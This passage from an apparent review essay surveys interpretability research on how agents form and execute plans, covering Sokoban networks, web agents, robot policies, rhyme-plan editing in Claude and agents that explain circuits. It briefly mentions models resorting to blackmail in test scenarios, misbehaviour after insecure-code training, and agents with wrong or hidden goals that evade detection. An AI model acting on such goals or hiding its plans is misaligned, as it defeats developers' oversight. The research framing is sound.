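The *closed-system* assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model, but the same computation may succeed one day and fail another because a website has changed.

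The evidence comes from the web agent that invented page elements. Amplifying a single layer's neuron block tenfold produced some invalid actions, but these were gibberish. The elements the agent invents without amplification are plausible, such as a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", so no single block seems to produce them.

Patching showed that the list of available actions matters. When the researchers corrupted the list, repairing activations in one late layer restored up to 0.36 of the probability of the word "Search", compared with less than 0.02 when they corrupted the task description. But this didn't show which property of the list causes the agent's mistakes. The researchers also tried to create matched pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen. The agent invented a replacement in only 38% of cases and otherwise picked another valid action, and the two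 runs soon led to different pages.

These experiments support the first two objections better than the third. Researchers can explain why an agent clicked a link without explaining whether the link worked. Aghzal and colleagues' November 2026 follow-up study of the same failure also omits the closed-system assumption. Inventing a page element is a doubtful example of a trajectory-level failure, because ordinary software could catch it by comparing the action with the list. The search that ended at Wikipedia is a better example, but the paper reports no experiments on it.

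### Plans in text, tools and memory

A Sokoban network can store its plan only in its activations. A language-model agent can also write its plan in its reasoning, save it to a file or infer it from a record of its own actions, and editing its activations leaves these other sources intact.

Researchers can edit the text too, but the agent may not follow the edited version. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits to models' reasoning in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by people or taken from other models had relatively small effects on what the model did. Replacements generated by the model itself had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the behaviour disappeared entirely. Text from outside the model can put it in an unfamiliar position and prompt it to correct the apparent error, so such edits may make a plan look less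 influential than it is.

Plans may also be spread over many activations. Okcu and colleagues trained a readout at the tokens where their steering had done no better than random edits, to predict how settled the model was on an action. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, though a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64.

They warn against concluding that these activations have no effect on the action, because they tested only some layers and directions, and nobody knows a steering direction that does work on this model. Sokoban researchers could check their method because their edits to the channels nearest the output worked almost every time. When another edit failed, they could be fairly sure that the method itself was sound.

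Most tools for finding features examine one token at a time, so they are poorly suited to detecting a commitment that builds up over several turns. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which may be better suited to this. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### Goals without labels

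Training a probe requires correct labels, and nobody has them for a language-model agent's goals. Looking only at failures doesn't solve this, because an agent with the wrong goal may complete its tasks for years. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a method for identifying what drove an agent's action, whether or not the task succeeded.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is more sceptical about using mechanistic tools to establish what a model believes or wants. It proposes starting with a careful account of how the model behaves in its normal setting, and compares this with neuroscience, where understanding the brain also requires studying behaviour. If that is right, researchers cannot establish an agent's goal just by finding a "goal" in its activations, because they need the behavioural account first to know what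 they have found.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog suggests judging explanations by how well they predict what a model will do when its input changes, which doesn't require knowing the true cause. For example, if a model makes a coding error because the names of some parameters misled it, renaming them should prevent the error. The same test could apply to a supposed goal, although it couldn't separate goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested.

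### Letting programs do the labelling

The best reply to the problem of size is that people may not have to inspect the parts themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues used a program to label channels in their other four Sokoban networks. The program tried different shifts and signs for each channel, and compared pairs of squares in which one square had a given future move and the other did not. It labelled a channel if the channel's values ranked the two squares correctly in at least 95% of pairs.

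The program's F1 of 73.7% was measured on the original network, where it found 31 box channels and people had found 20. Nobody hand-labelled the other four networks, so its accuracy on them is unknown. Still, it found similar kernels in all five, which is good evidence that the structures are not an accident of one training run. The program relies on people having already worked out what a path channel looks like, so it can find the same structures in similar networks but would miss a plan in an unfamiliar format.

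Hanna and Ameisen automated a similar step in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their program counts a feature as relevant to a planned word if the feature makes that word more likely or if the word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. They describe their work as the largest feature-circuit study on open models. It stopped at 14 billion parameters partly because they had no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter model, which they could test only by looking at its outputs. They also knew the format of the plans in advance, because they were looking for single words.

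Language-model agents could in principle also come up with the format. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain 163 components of 84 small circuits, whose workings were known because the circuits came from short programs. For each component, an agent observes the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test it and runs the code. If the test fails, the agent tries another hypothesis, up to three in all.

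The researchers also tried three of the models on a circuit from Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers.

| Model running the agent | Component type correct | Task identified | Code ran without error | Roles correct in Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
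| Qwen-3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The component scores are less impressive than they look. There were only five component types, and 72 of the 163 components belonged to one type, so always guessing that type would score 44%. The circuits contained two components on average, and the agents didn't have to find them.

The agents are better at guessing what a circuit does than at checking their guesses. Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct types by only four to seven points for the three strongest models. Khan and colleagues also gave some of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the task as often as their own system did, but performed a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

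Gemini was the best at identifying tasks in the small circuits but got seven of the ten roles in the Llama circuit wrong, often because it mistook activations that accompany the answer for ones that cause it. Researchers made the same mistake when interpreting probes in Sokoban. With a large agent, there would be no known correct answer to check against, so a plausible but untested explanation could easily pass for a discovery. Khan and colleagues therefore see the immediate use of AI research agents as helping human researchers. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but the weak test plans may be harder to fix.

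### Robots that know the instruction

Robot policies fall between board games and web agents. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as which object to pick up, and outputs the robot's movements. Its world is physical and continuous, but its tasks are short and researchers can rerun them in simulation. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that relatively little interpretability research had been done on robotics. Several more studies appeared in 2026.

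Their findings resemble those on language-model agents. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could read the information linking the instruction to the scene with over 99% accuracy, and locates the failure later, where the model turns this information into action. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar gap, and its method partly answers the objection about stationarity. Each time the robot replans, the researchers change the instruction and hold everything else fixed, including the images, the robot's position and the random noise. They never carry out the alternative actions, so the two runs can't diverge. They apply the model's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which movement those layers would produce. This gives a controlled comparison at each step, though it can't show how an early choice affects a much later one.

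Researchers have also edited robot policies while they run. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a way to strengthen or weaken chosen features without disturbing anything else. If *z*ᵢ is a feature's activity and *d*ᵢ its direction in activation space, the edited activations are

*h*′ = *h* + (α − 1) Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where the sum covers only the chosen features. Setting α to 0 removes them, 1 changes nothing and 2 doubles them. The researchers then watch what the robot does, which is a more demanding test than looking at a single output.

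These experiments concern instructions and individual features. None involves reading out a sequence of later subgoals and replacing it with another, as researchers did with routes in Sokoban.

### A rabbit becomes a mouse

Claude Opus 4.6 is probably the largest system in which researchers have both decoded and edited a plan, in this case a plan for a rhyme. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it".

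A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic also used on the cybersecurity incidents, pairs the model that explains an activation in words with a second model that tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and the trained versions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Because the explanation is free-form text, researchers don't have to choose a plan format in advance.

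At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's activations at that one token:

*h*′ = *h* + α|*h*| Δ/|Δ|

The strength α sets the length of the change relative to the original activation *h*, so at α = 0.5 the change is half as long as *h*. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

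The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the edit doesn't produce a fully coherent new plan. This may be because the layer was the wrong one, the plan is spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction lost some information.

The result shows that a model's size doesn't prevent researchers from finding and changing a plan inside it, although these researchers knew from earlier work where to look. It doesn't show that they could do the same for a plan made of actions. The Sokoban network is still the clearest example of both reading and rewriting that kind of plan.

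### How much understanding is enough?

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that interpretability centred on the model fails for agentic systems. They say current methods explain single outputs, whereas failures arise over time from interactions between the model, its tools and its memory. For example, Zavattari and colleagues traced their agent's repeated questions to a fault in its software. But many other failures do come from the model, so the argument supports studying the rest of the system as well as the model.

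Others think that developers can manage without looking inside an agent, by testing its behaviour thoroughly and training away whatever goes wrong. Aghzal and colleagues reply in their position paper that tests may miss rare failures, and that training can have side effects that nobody tests for. They cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated situations. This shows that testing and training have gaps, but not that interpretability can fill them, and the paper's own case study gives mixed evidence on whether it can.

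A middle position is that developers can predict or steer an agent's behaviour to some extent without fully understanding its mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering of the Sokoban network as partial, but they could still extend the network's routes by strengthening some of its weights. In their November study, Aghzal and colleagues could detect a web agent's decision in advance and steer the agent away from failure, but could not explain how it made that decision.

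But without an explanation, developers can't tell when the handle will stop working. Aghzal and colleagues report that steering corrected 85% of the web agent's invented actions with the JSON list, but only 58% with a numbered list. If the agent invented actions equally often in both formats, about 18% of its steps would still be invalid after steering with the numbered list, compared with about 10% with the JSON list. Handles also may not transfer between models. The training confined to a few layers, for example, worked reliably on only one of five models.

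This kind of handle is therefore most useful when developers can retest it after every change to the agent and can easily see when the handle fails. Both conditions hold when the agent invents a page element, but neither holds when it has reason to hide its plan. Developers would need to know much more about how the agent forms its plans to deal with hidden ones.
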